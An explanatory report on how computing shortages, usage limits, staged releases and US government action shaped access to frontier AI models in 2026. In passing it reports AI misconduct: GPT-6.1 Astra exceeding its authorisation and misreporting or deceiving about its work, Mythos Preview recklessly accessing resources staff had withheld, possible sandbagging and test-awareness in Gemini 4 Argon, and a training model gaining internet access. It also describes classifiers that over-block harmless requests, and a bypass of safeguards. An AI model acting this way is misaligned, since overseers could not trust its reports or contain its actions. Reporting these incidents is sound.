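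Anthropic could also end up with too much capacity. Kahn points out that it owes much of the money for computing no matter how little it uses, while many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic is offering businesses cheaper tokens if they commit to a minimum amount for several years.

### Are the limits really about capacity?

Several AI companies cut their usage limits at the same time. In *Starving Genies*, Kent Beck, a software engineer known for work on programming methods, thinks they did so because investors' patience was short. In Beck's view, usage limits show investors that a company is moving towards profit. Beck doubts that a shortage of chips could be the reason, since Google and Amazon make their own, and argues that shortages of data centres or power would affect different companies at different times. Beck also thinks the companies could afford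 the computing, because investors would pay for it.

The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. AI companies compete for the same memory, turbines and rented chips, so a general shortage or a sudden increase in the use of agents would affect them all at about the same time. A wish to impress investors would not easily explain the 48% rise in the price of renting a Blackwell chip.

Anthropic's later behaviour also counts against Beck's view. It raised limits as soon as it had more chips on the way. It also paid a premium for short-term computing capacity so that it could serve more customers, even though this was in the last full quarter before its stock market listing, when it had most reason to show a profit.

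A simpler financial explanation is that flat-rate subscriptions lose money on heavy users. Heim argues that someone who uses AI ten times as much costs the provider about ten times as much but pays the same $20 a month. When Anthropic announced its first weekly limits in July 2025, it said that one user on a $200 plan had consumed tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

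Price explains some of the limits well. In the first half of 2026, serving customers cost Anthropic about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. If the same ratio holds for use at list prices, Anthropic starts to lose money on a $200 subscriber after about $1,300 of use a month. Few people use that much in chats, but an agent that runs all day easily could. The cap on Fable also looks like a matter of price, because subscribers who reach it can keep going if they pay for the extra use.

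Customers who pay by the token also had outages and limits on how fast they could send requests, which flat rates can't explain. Businesses that pay for what they use provide about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, so it had a strong reason to serve them. The peak-hour rules also point to scarcity, because chips run short only when many people want them at once, while a subscriber who costs more than they pay loses the company money at any hour.

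### Has a lack of chips kept models off the market?

OpenAI has said in the past that it did not have enough computing capacity. When it launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company was out of GPUs, the chips that run its models. Subscribers to the $200 plan got the model first, and those on the $20 plan had to wait about a week. In August 2025 Altman told reporters that OpenAI had better models but lacked the capacity to offer them.

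Those statements do not describe OpenAI's delays in 2026 well. The company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour, and the US government asked it to restrict GPT-5.6. OpenAI lifted its five-hour limits three days after GPT-5.6 went on general sale, which it would probably not have done if it had been short of chips for the launch. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, though observers suspect that limited capacity also helped to keep it from the public.

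Fable 5 is the closest recent parallel to GPT-4.5. Anthropic gave capacity as a reason for limiting subscribers' access to it, but anyone could still buy it through the API. So in 2026, as far as is known, scarce computing has mostly led companies to ration models already on sale. But companies don't have to explain why they keep a model to themselves, and they could withhold a very large one both for safety and because it would occupy too many chips.

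### Did people use more when the limits rose?

Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, when it got access to Colossus 1 and doubled its five-hour usage limits. Much of that growth came before the deal, since annualised revenue had already passed $30 billion in April, and the launch of Fable 5 in June may also have contributed. A good test of the extra capacity's effect would compare how many tokens the same subscribers used before and after the limits doubled, but neither company has published those figures.

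OpenAI's figures have the same problem. Its coding tool, Codex, had 4 million weekly users in the spring, and OpenAI announced 6 million active users on the day it suspended the five-hour limits in July. But OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work only three days earlier, and the increase came before the suspension could have had much effect.

Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing at high short-term prices because customers wanted more than it could supply, and its revenue rose by $5.4 billion that quarter. Better models and new customers account for some of the increase, but Anthropic could not have met all the added demand without more chips. Computing capacity therefore probably limited the use of Claude in 2026.

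Computing capacity was less of a limit on the use of AI as a whole. When Retool left Anthropic, it took its work to OpenAI, and other customers could turn to open-weight models that many companies sell. A shortage at one provider reduces total use only if the others are full too, or if their models can't do the job. This came closest to happening in the spring, when several companies rationed use at once.

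Weekly limits most affect people who run agents for hours, mainly programmers. Most receptionists in the survey by Bick and colleagues don't use AI at work, so a higher limit wouldn't help them.

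## How does staged release work, and how long does it delay access?

Price and usage limits matter only once a developer has put a model on sale. In 2026, developers mostly released their strongest models in stages. For two of the year's biggest releases, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 13 days passed between the first outside access and general availability.

Staged release goes back to GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it first published only the smallest version. It published the full model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

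### From risk tests to general sale

Developers now usually stage a release by user instead of by model size. Before giving a model to any outside customer, they test whether it has reached a risk threshold, a level of ability at which it could contribute seriously to a disaster such as a major cyberattack or a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two such thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

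OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the web browsers Chromium and Firefox. Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it didn't produce a complete working attack by itself, so OpenAI rated it below Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says such tests can't cover every way people might use a model, and gives this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release.

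GPT-6 Astra came closer to the Critical threshold. On August 7, after internal tests suggested that Astra might reach it, OpenAI paused its own work with the model until it had stricter security, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. The AZB's *OpenAI Begins Rolling Out GPT-6 as AI Safety Concerns Grow* reported that Astra's later release also began with selected customers.

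Threshold tests aren't always conclusive. Mowshowitz points out in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google could not rule out that Argon had reached some of its thresholds. Argon also recognised much more often that it was being tested, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on whether the model deliberately underperformed. A developer that can learn less from the tests has to rely more on safeguards.

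Building those safeguards takes people and time. In the month before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number working on its cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6's safeguards. These include classifiers that check the model's output as it appears, and in riskier cases the answer can pause while a larger model reviews the conversation.

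Vetted partners are usually the first outsiders to use the model. Google opened Argon on September 30 through its Fairwind Program, which gives organisations early access for defending software. Fairwind has more than 650 partners, but only some of them got Argon, with priority for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technology platforms, according to Diario TI's *Google reserva el primer acceso a Gemini 4 Argon*. They had to use phishing-resistant logins and keep records of use. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* also lists background checks on applicants and a ban on sharing or reselling access. Only teams working on security may use the models, so a bank's analysts could not have used Argon to write reports.

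Paying customers got access next, on October 13, when *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model's release to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. People needed a paid plan or paid API access, and free users of Gemini still could not choose Argon, as Digital Trends noted, although Google described the model as available to everyone. The payment requirement probably has more to do with cost than safety, because somebody planning a cyberattack can afford a subscription, though payment does make users somewhat easier to identify.

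### What are the gates at OpenAI?

OpenAI's November account explains what changes between its three stages. During research, OpenAI can't yet rely on a model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend), so it depends heavily on containment. It trains frontier models inside layers of isolation, without live internet access, and continually uses teams of its strongest models to search for ways out.

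In internal deployment, employees can let the model use the internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems. Containment is no longer the main safeguard, so OpenAI relies more on alignment and live monitoring, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI watches especially for attempts to get around restrictions or send out sensitive data. The last safety review comes before external deployment, the stage where the company has the least control over what people ask the model to do.

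OpenAI now prepares safety cases for these decisions, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for its next use. It also tests how reliably monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Monitoring is easier when a model's written reasoning includes its intention to cheat.

These checks are all OpenAI's own. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's advice under the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI said in August it was revising.

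OpenAI acknowledges that the requirements slow its releases. Some of the delay occurs long before customers hear about a model, so it isn't included in the number of days between a preview and general sale. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days from September 20, after a model in training gained limited internet access. The earlier pause on Astra had also lasted at least 11 days.

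On September 28 OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra at the last stage before release. The company had planned to release it in October, according to the Cyprus Mail. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, cited the model's tendency to exceed its authorisation and the way it reported its work to the user, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The Wall Street Journal reported a more serious problem, that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. OpenAI's public statement does not use the word "deception", but a model that misreports its own actions would fit both Jain's description and the Journal's.

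This sort of fault is harder to fix during a short preview than a risk of misuse. A developer can add a new classifier to a finished model to block dangerous requests. If the model exceeds its instructions, the developer will probably have to train it further and repeat the tests. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Mowshowitz complained that GPT-6.2 often goes beyond what the user asked for, which suggests that the problem was not completely fixed.

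### What part does the US government play?

In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before public release. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their existing testing agreements. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, but it had no permanent legal standing.

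On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to submit their most powerful models for government review up to 30 days before public release. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* describes the review as voluntary. The order also bars federal agencies from requiring a licence or advance clearance.

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, after Amazon researchers reported a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The controls led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the action the first known US use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic had worked with the government on Fable 5's security before the launch, and officials had reportedly raised no objection to its release.

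Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back on June 26, after 14 days. Fable 5 returned to users around the world on July 1, after 19 days. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait longer for Anthropic to restore access, and some of Anthropic's foreign security partners still did not have Mythos 5.

The suspension may have done little for security. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 found in Amazon's tests. Those models stayed on sale throughout. Anthropic is an interested party, but it also wrote that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The government issued the order before that testing, and it may have preferred to stop access first and investigate afterwards.

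In its first statement on the order, Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers. No developer can guarantee that nobody will ever bypass its safeguards. Anthropic still thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law. It is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating how serious a bypass is. The rating would depend on how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on how much it adds to existing tools.

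GPT-5.6 was the next model up for release, and it began with the preview for 20 partners. Sam Altman told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. OpenAI had already briefed senior officials when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly called Altman to warn against going ahead without agreement from more agencies.

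CAISI tested GPT-5.6 during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had approved OpenAI's public launch. A White House official denied this, saying that the timing of releases rests "entirely with the companies" and that they don't need permission.

The official was right about the formal rules. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government* noted that binding standards for such releases did not yet exist. But OpenAI probably did not feel free to refuse, because it made its decision two weeks after an order had taken a competitor's newest models off the market, and it publicly disagreed with the limits it accepted.

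They still don't, at least at federal level. On September 29 Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a one-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. Trump called this approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On October 4 he announced an interagency group to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027.

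A US developer can release a model without a licence, but officials can ask for early access. Since June, developers have known that officials may use export controls if they don't like the result.

### How long are the delays?

The table compares the main cases. The delay runs from the first outside access to general availability unless noted otherwise.

| Model | First outside access | General access | Days of delay | Stated reason | Who decided |
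|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 14, 2019 (smallest version) | November 5, 2019 (full version) | 264 | Fear of fake news and spam | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early April 2026 | None; Fable 5, a model of the same class, on June 9 | About two months | Hacking ability | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | June 9; off from June 12 to July 1 | 19, after launch | A way past its safeguards | Commerce Department; Anthropic extended the ban to all users |
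| GPT-5.6 | June 26 | July 9 | 13 | Government request and further testing | OpenAI under government pressure; the White House denies giving approval |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 30 | October 13 (paying customers) | 13 | Stronger safeguards and early access for defenders | Google |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | None announced | None; GPT-6.2 Astra in November | Less than two months after the planned October release | Exceeding its authorisation and poor reporting of its work | OpenAI |

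The 13-day wait was short compared with the time between model generations. GPT-6 came just over a year after GPT-5, and Gemini 4 nearly a year after Gemini 3, so the wait was less than 4% of either interval. Google had released another flagship model in February, according to Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled*, and the wait was about 6% of the time between that release and Gemini 4.

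Smaller updates arrive much faster. SC Media's *Google launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber* reported that Google launched Gemini 3.8 Flash three weeks after its previous release. If a developer released a model every three weeks and gave partners each one 13 days early, everyone else would be one version behind for more than half the time, but never two.

METR's figures on how fast models improve give another way to judge the wait. If the length of task a model can finish doubles every 3.6 months, then over d days it grows by a factor of

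2^(d/110)

With a 13-day delay, people without early access would be using a model that can handle tasks about 8% shorter than the newest one can. With a two-month delay, the tasks would be about a third shorter. A nine-month delay, like GPT-2's, would leave the public with models that could handle tasks only a fifth as long. These estimates assume smooth progress, and a single release can be a much larger step, but they show why a nine-month wait would set the public back much further now than it did in 2019.

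The days in the table are not all extra delay. Without a partner stage, OpenAI might have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, or it might have kept testing the model privately and announced it on July 9. In the second case, the preview gave 20 partners earlier access and delayed nobody else. OpenAI's objections suggest that it would have preferred to release the model sooner, so at least some of the 13 days were probably a real delay. Argon's delay is harder to judge. Bloomberg reported before the launch that some people at Google worried the model might not match competitors, so Google may also have had commercial reasons to announce it while still preparing a full launch.

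The table also leaves out most of what happens before a model's first outside access. For example, thousands of Google employees were already using Argon when the company announced it. The table also covers mainly models that reached the public in some form. In July Google limited Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a specialised security model, to governments and trusted partners. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) reported that Google gave no date for general release. An average delay that included such models would be meaningless, because they may never be generally released.

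### Safeguards still limit use after release

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including ordinary ones about health, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the release for everyone by weeks or months while the company developed a more precise classifier.

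On August 7 Anthropic narrowed the block, which in its tests cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. For somebody who wanted Fable 5 to explain a blood test, useful access may have come 59 days after the launch, compared with 13 days for GPT-5.6 or Argon. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic has since opened a verification programme that gives life scientists access to some models with looser restrictions. This is staged release by profession, which can continue long after a model's launch.

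So many harmless requests get blocked because harmful ones are rare. Suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful:

| Classifier (invented) | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 95 of 100 | About 10,000 (1%) |
| Wide | 99 of 100 | About 50,000 (5%) |

The wide classifier stops four more harmful requests but blocks 40,000 more harmless ones, or 10,000 for each additional harmful request stopped. That could be worthwhile if one of the four would have helped somebody make a biological weapon, but it would not be if all four sought information that is easy to find elsewhere.

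Anthropic deliberately gave Fable 5 a much wider safety margin than its earlier models. The cybersecurity classifier it added before restoring Fable 5 in July blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so the government's order affected programmers even after it ended. OpenAI also warned that GPT-5.6's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, particularly in security, where defence and attack can look alike at first.

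Users can't always see these limits. Fable 5 launched with hidden safeguards against its use in developing advanced language models. Anthropic decided to make them visible after complaints, and its spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". A researcher who gets a poor answer because of a hidden limit may wrongly conclude that the model isn't capable enough.

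Anthropic also keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get past the safeguards. It admitted that this policy causes real difficulties with its customers. A law firm or hospital with strict rules on confidential data might be unable to use Fable 5, even if it could afford the model and did not intend to ask it anything dangerous.

### Does staging give developers time to fix problems?

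OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to find out whether its safeguards stopped misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their normal work. Google likewise planned to use early testers' feedback to strengthen Argon's safeguards, according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*. A fault is easier to fix while 20 organisations have access than when millions do, and fewer people can exploit it in the meantime.

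However, trusted partners may not find the faults that matter. They have little reason to attack the safeguards, and may hardly notice them if their own access is less restricted. Amazon's finding reached the government within three days of Fable 5's public launch, although Anthropic had spent weeks preparing the safeguards and had worked with officials beforehand. Public release is still the final test of the safeguards, but developers can find some faults earlier by paying people to attack the model during the preview, as OpenAI did, using outside experts as well as automated searches.

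The evidence is better for problems with accuracy and convenience. Anthropic needed about two months after launch to cut unnecessary biology blocks by 85%. A 13-day preview would have been too short for that, so having well-tuned safeguards before general release would require a much longer delay than those for GPT-5.6 and Argon.

### Do defenders get a useful head start?

Models that can find and repair software flaws can also help attackers exploit them. Developers can give defenders access first so that they can look for flaws before everyone else can. Tulsee Doshi, who leads product work on Gemini, gave this as a reason for starting Argon's rollout with security teams. In early testing, the model found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide, which could have exposed sensitive personal information. Google said earlier leading models had missed the flaw.

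After a flaw is found, the software's maker has to write and test a repair, and then every hospital has to install it. Thirteen days may be enough to produce the repair, but it is very little time for hospitals to install it, especially those that can't easily take a system offline. A longer head start would protect more hospitals but would also keep a useful model from everyone else for longer.

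Defenders outside the programme get less from it. Google told organisations that don't qualify for Fairwind to use CodeMender, its agent for finding and repairing flaws, with publicly available models. These organisations also benefit when a partner repairs software they use. But a small company with its own unusual software has to wait for the general release, when attackers can buy the model too. Argon's safeguards are meant to stop the model from helping those attackers, so the value of a head start depends on how much one expects the safeguards to miss.

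### What do people lose by waiting?

OpenAI objected to the process for GPT-5.6 mainly because it kept the best tools from "users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners who need them". Each person loses little from a delay, but the total can be large. Suppose a new model saves a programmer half an hour a day more than the previous one. A 13-day delay covers about nine working days, so that programmer would lose four and a half hours, and a million such programmers would lose 4.5 million hours.

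People can keep using the previous model during a preview, so they miss only the new model's improvements. A single serious cyberattack could easily do more harm than that. But users will almost certainly lose hours that the new model would have saved them, and it is hard to judge whether the delay is worthwhile because nobody knows how many attacks a preview prevents.

Suddenly withdrawing a model is worse than delaying its release. A company that has not yet received GPT-5.6 can keep working as before, but one that had built a product on Fable 5 on June 10 had to switch models two days later. Anthropic's other models remained available, which limited the damage. Still, a customer that had to switch might hesitate to depend on the next new model, so the order could have reduced use for longer than 19 days.

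A short delay can also give a few companies an advantage over their competitors. Twenty organisations had GPT-5.6 thirteen days before the rest of the market. A single head start of that length is unlikely to change which firms succeed, but partners who get every new model early would always be somewhat ahead. Nationality also affected access in June, since the order named foreign nationals and the first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were American. Supporters of staging can reasonably reply that a power company needs a cyber model sooner than an advertising agency does. That argument is strongest when the developer publishes its criteria for choosing who gets early access. Google has set out conditions for Fairwind partners, but as of July it had not explained how it chose the users of Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber.

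### Can outsiders check a model that only partners can use?

Once a model is on general sale, independent researchers can test it without the developer's permission. During a preview, and even more so before it, they depend on the developer for access, so a company could make claims about the model's abilities or safety that few people can check.

Staging can also allow more checking before the public gets the model. CAISI has tested unreleased models, and on November 16 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work with it as "embedded assessors". Anthropic has promised a similar programme. With a single worldwide launch, such tests could stop the release only if they took place before it.

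In September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". But Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Evaluators from Apollo Research, one of the four, have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and isn't on an approved list.

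OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. For now, the assessors can examine things that paying customers never see, but they need OpenAI's agreement for much of it. A researcher who buys access after the general release doesn't need that agreement, but the model they test has the public safeguards switched on.

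## Was Claude Mythos Preview held back for safety or for cost?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, and said that ordinary customers could not buy it. About 50 organisations got access through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and repair flaws in important software. Eleven of them, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, coordinated directly with Anthropic, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*. Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity, and Anthropic donated $100 million in credits for the work.

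Anthropic said it held back Claude Mythos Preview mainly because of the model's hacking ability. Many observers suspected that another reason, or the main one, was a shortage of the computing capacity needed to serve such a large model. Both reasons may have applied, and it is hard to tell from the public evidence how much each mattered.

### The case for safety

In the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its decision to withhold the model from general release was "largely due to" the model's cybersecurity skills, which allows for other reasons. The decision was voluntary, since according to a footnote, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, did not require the restriction. Anthropic also judged that the risk from new chemical or biological weapons would stay low even with general release, so the safety argument depends mostly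 on the risk of hacking.

Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. In a test on one part of the Firefox browser, it produced a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) 72% of the time, compared with less than 1% for Opus 4.6. The test left out Firefox's other defences, and most successes depended on two flaws that have since been fixed, so it overstates the threat to real users. But Mythos Preview had also found thousands of flaws in widely used software, and 99% of them were still unfixed when Anthropic made its announcement. Selling the model that day would have given attackers the same tool before the software's makers had fixed those flaws.

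Understanding AI also points to a risk that doesn't require an attacker. Claude Code runs on users' own computers and can often reach their files. In a few dozen significant incidents inside Anthropic, Mythos Preview took reckless measures to finish a task, sometimes accessing resources that staff had deliberately kept from it. The worst cases involved early versions, and Anthropic found the final model less reckless overall than its predecessors. But a model that is good at breaking into systems can do more damage when it makes a mistake.

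Anthropic had also been cautious before there was any publicity to gain. It ran a 24-hour alignment review, a step it had not taken for any earlier model, before letting staff use an early version widely from February 24.

### The case for cost

Ben Thompson made the best published case for cost a week after the announcement, in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*. He notes that AI chips are so expensive that their owners keep them busy all the time, so running a new model takes chips away from other work. Anthropic was already short of computing capacity for its existing models, so serving Mythos Preview widely would have meant worse service for other customers. Subscribers on flat-rate plans would have been the biggest problem.

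The prices suggest how serious this could have been. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times as much as Opus 4.6. Suppose that those prices reflect the computing each model uses, and that customers moved a tenth of their tokens from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The computing needed to serve them would then be

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4

times as much as before. Anthropic would have had to find 40% more serving capacity in the same spring that it was cutting usage limits at peak hours.

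A draft of Anthropic's announcement, which leaked in March, described the model as "very expensive for us to serve". Understanding AI could not confirm that its copy was the leaked document, but Fortune had described the leak in similar terms. Anthropic's testers also found the model most useful for jobs they could leave running for hours, which use far more tokens than a chat.

Thompson saw a second commercial benefit in limiting access to the model. Competitors can train a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic had accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges. A model that fewer people can use is harder to copy, and Anthropic can charge more for it.

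On the day of the announcement, Ben Pouladian argued in the newsletter BEP Research that the real constraint was hardware and "not primarily about safety". Thompson didn't go that far. In Stratechery, he presented cost as an additional reason for the restriction and supported using Mythos to repair software before attackers have anything similar.

### What should one expect to see?

The two explanations lead to different expectations about how Anthropic would restrict the model and what would make it stop.

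| | If hacking ability was the reason | If cost or capacity was the reason |
|---|---|---|
| First customers | Organisations that protect important software | Those who will pay the most |
| Permitted uses | Defence | Anything a customer will pay for |
| What ends the restriction | Better safeguards | More chips, or a cheaper model |
| The public version | Blocks dangerous requests | Has a high price, tight limits or both |
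| The version with fewer safeguards | Stays restricted | Goes on sale when capacity allows |

Project Glasswing looks more like a safety measure than a cost measure. If Anthropic had only wanted to earn as much as possible from scarce chips, it could have sold Mythos Preview to banks and drug companies for any work they liked. Instead it allowed only security work and paid for a lot of it. But a company with few spare chips could also have managed a programme this small. Even if the $100 million in credits had cost Anthropic $100 million in computing, that would be only about 4% of what it spent serving paying customers in the first half of the year.

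Anthropic soon proposed giving about 70 more companies access, for a total of around 120, but the White House objected, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. Officials cited security, but they also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the new partners without hindering the government's own use. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* names the president's AI adviser, David Sacks, among those who thought Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors.

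Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying, "Compute is not a constraint." The spokesperson was answering a question about some 70 organisations, and Anthropic could easily have had enough chips for them but far too few for the public. The statement therefore does not necessarily contradict the company's later prospectus, in which it told investors that demand had consistently exceeded its computing capacity. Anthropic later extended Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries.

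If hacking was the danger, Anthropic could have blocked requests about hacking and sold the model for everything else, as it did nine weeks later. This complicates the safety explanation. Either the safeguards weren't ready in April, or Anthropic didn't have enough chips to sell the model widely.

### What changed in June?

Claude Fable 5 went on general sale on June 9 alongside Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity and biology, as well as some chemistry requests and apparent attempts to distil the model. Users get a message when the weaker Opus 4.8 answers a flagged request instead, and customers can choose to have Fable 5 refuse, according to *Behold Mythos!*, from DeepLearning.AI's newsletter.

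Anthropic said in April that broader access would depend on building good enough safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Dianne Na Penn's explanation in June, that Anthropic had become more confident in its safeguards, fits that condition. Anthropic also put extra staff on cybersecurity safeguards before the launch, which it would have had little reason to do if it had only been waiting for chips.

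However, the Colossus 1 deal in May increased Anthropic's supply of chips in the same few weeks. Thompson had predicted in April that Anthropic would soon buy more computing at a high price. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* lists, among competing theories, that new computing deals made the June launch possible. Since the safeguards and the supply of chips improved at the same time, the launch date is consistent with both explanations.

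The price is ambiguous evidence too. Fable 5 costs 40% as much per token as Mythos Preview and twice as much as Opus 4.8. If prices again reflect computing costs, moving a tenth of customers' tokens from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 would require 10% more serving capacity, compared with 40% more for Mythos Preview. Anthropic may therefore have released the model once it was cheap enough to run. It may instead have accepted a smaller profit on Fable 5, or set Mythos Preview's price high to discourage partners from wasting tokens. Outsiders cannot tell which from the prices, because Anthropic has not published either model's size or serving cost.

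Anthropic cut its price by 60% on the day it opened sales to everyone, which a company trying hard to hold down demand would not normally do. It did ration Fable 5 on its subscription plans, though, and cited capacity. For customers who paid by the token, the price alone discouraged a lot of use. Drew Breunig, whom Willison quotes, wrote in August that developers started to think about which work to give to which model because Fable was so expensive and Opus was good enough for most coding. A company can therefore use a high price and tight limits to control demand for an expensive model without keeping it off the market.

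The restrictions on Mythos 5 are stronger evidence for the safety explanation. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Mythos 5 had the same underlying model and the same price as Fable 5. Their tokens should cost Anthropic about the same to produce, apart from the expense of running the classifiers. Cost therefore can't explain why anybody could buy Fable 5 but only approved organisations could use Mythos 5.

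Anthropic also kept the restriction after the price fell. *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the newest version at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, less than a third of what Mythos Preview cost. Security teams and life scientists can now apply for access, but Anthropic still vets them. Fable 5.2, again the same underlying model with more safeguards, is on general sale. So Anthropic restricts hacking ability even when it can afford to serve the model. That makes its explanation in April more believable, but does not prove that Anthropic had the chips for a public launch then.

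### Was the danger real?

If Mythos Preview had been no better at hacking than models already on sale, Anthropic's explanation would look like an excuse. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on several cybersecurity benchmarks and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence two days after Fable 5 went on sale.

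Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can develop an exploit for a flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some comparisons that made the two models look equal used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Glasswing partners received. Others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

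The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws is weaker. Reports of serious flaws across 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing paid for a great deal of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software that several AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Its practical advantage may be that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious, so people spend less time checking its findings.

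Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also found that the model improved on earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many stages. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities "aren't just 'hype'" and that releasing it widely would probably have forced software makers to fix flaws much faster. These findings rule out the idea that Anthropic invented the danger, but they are weaker evidence about its motive, because the company could have been both right about the danger and short of chips.

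### Was the model too expensive to use?

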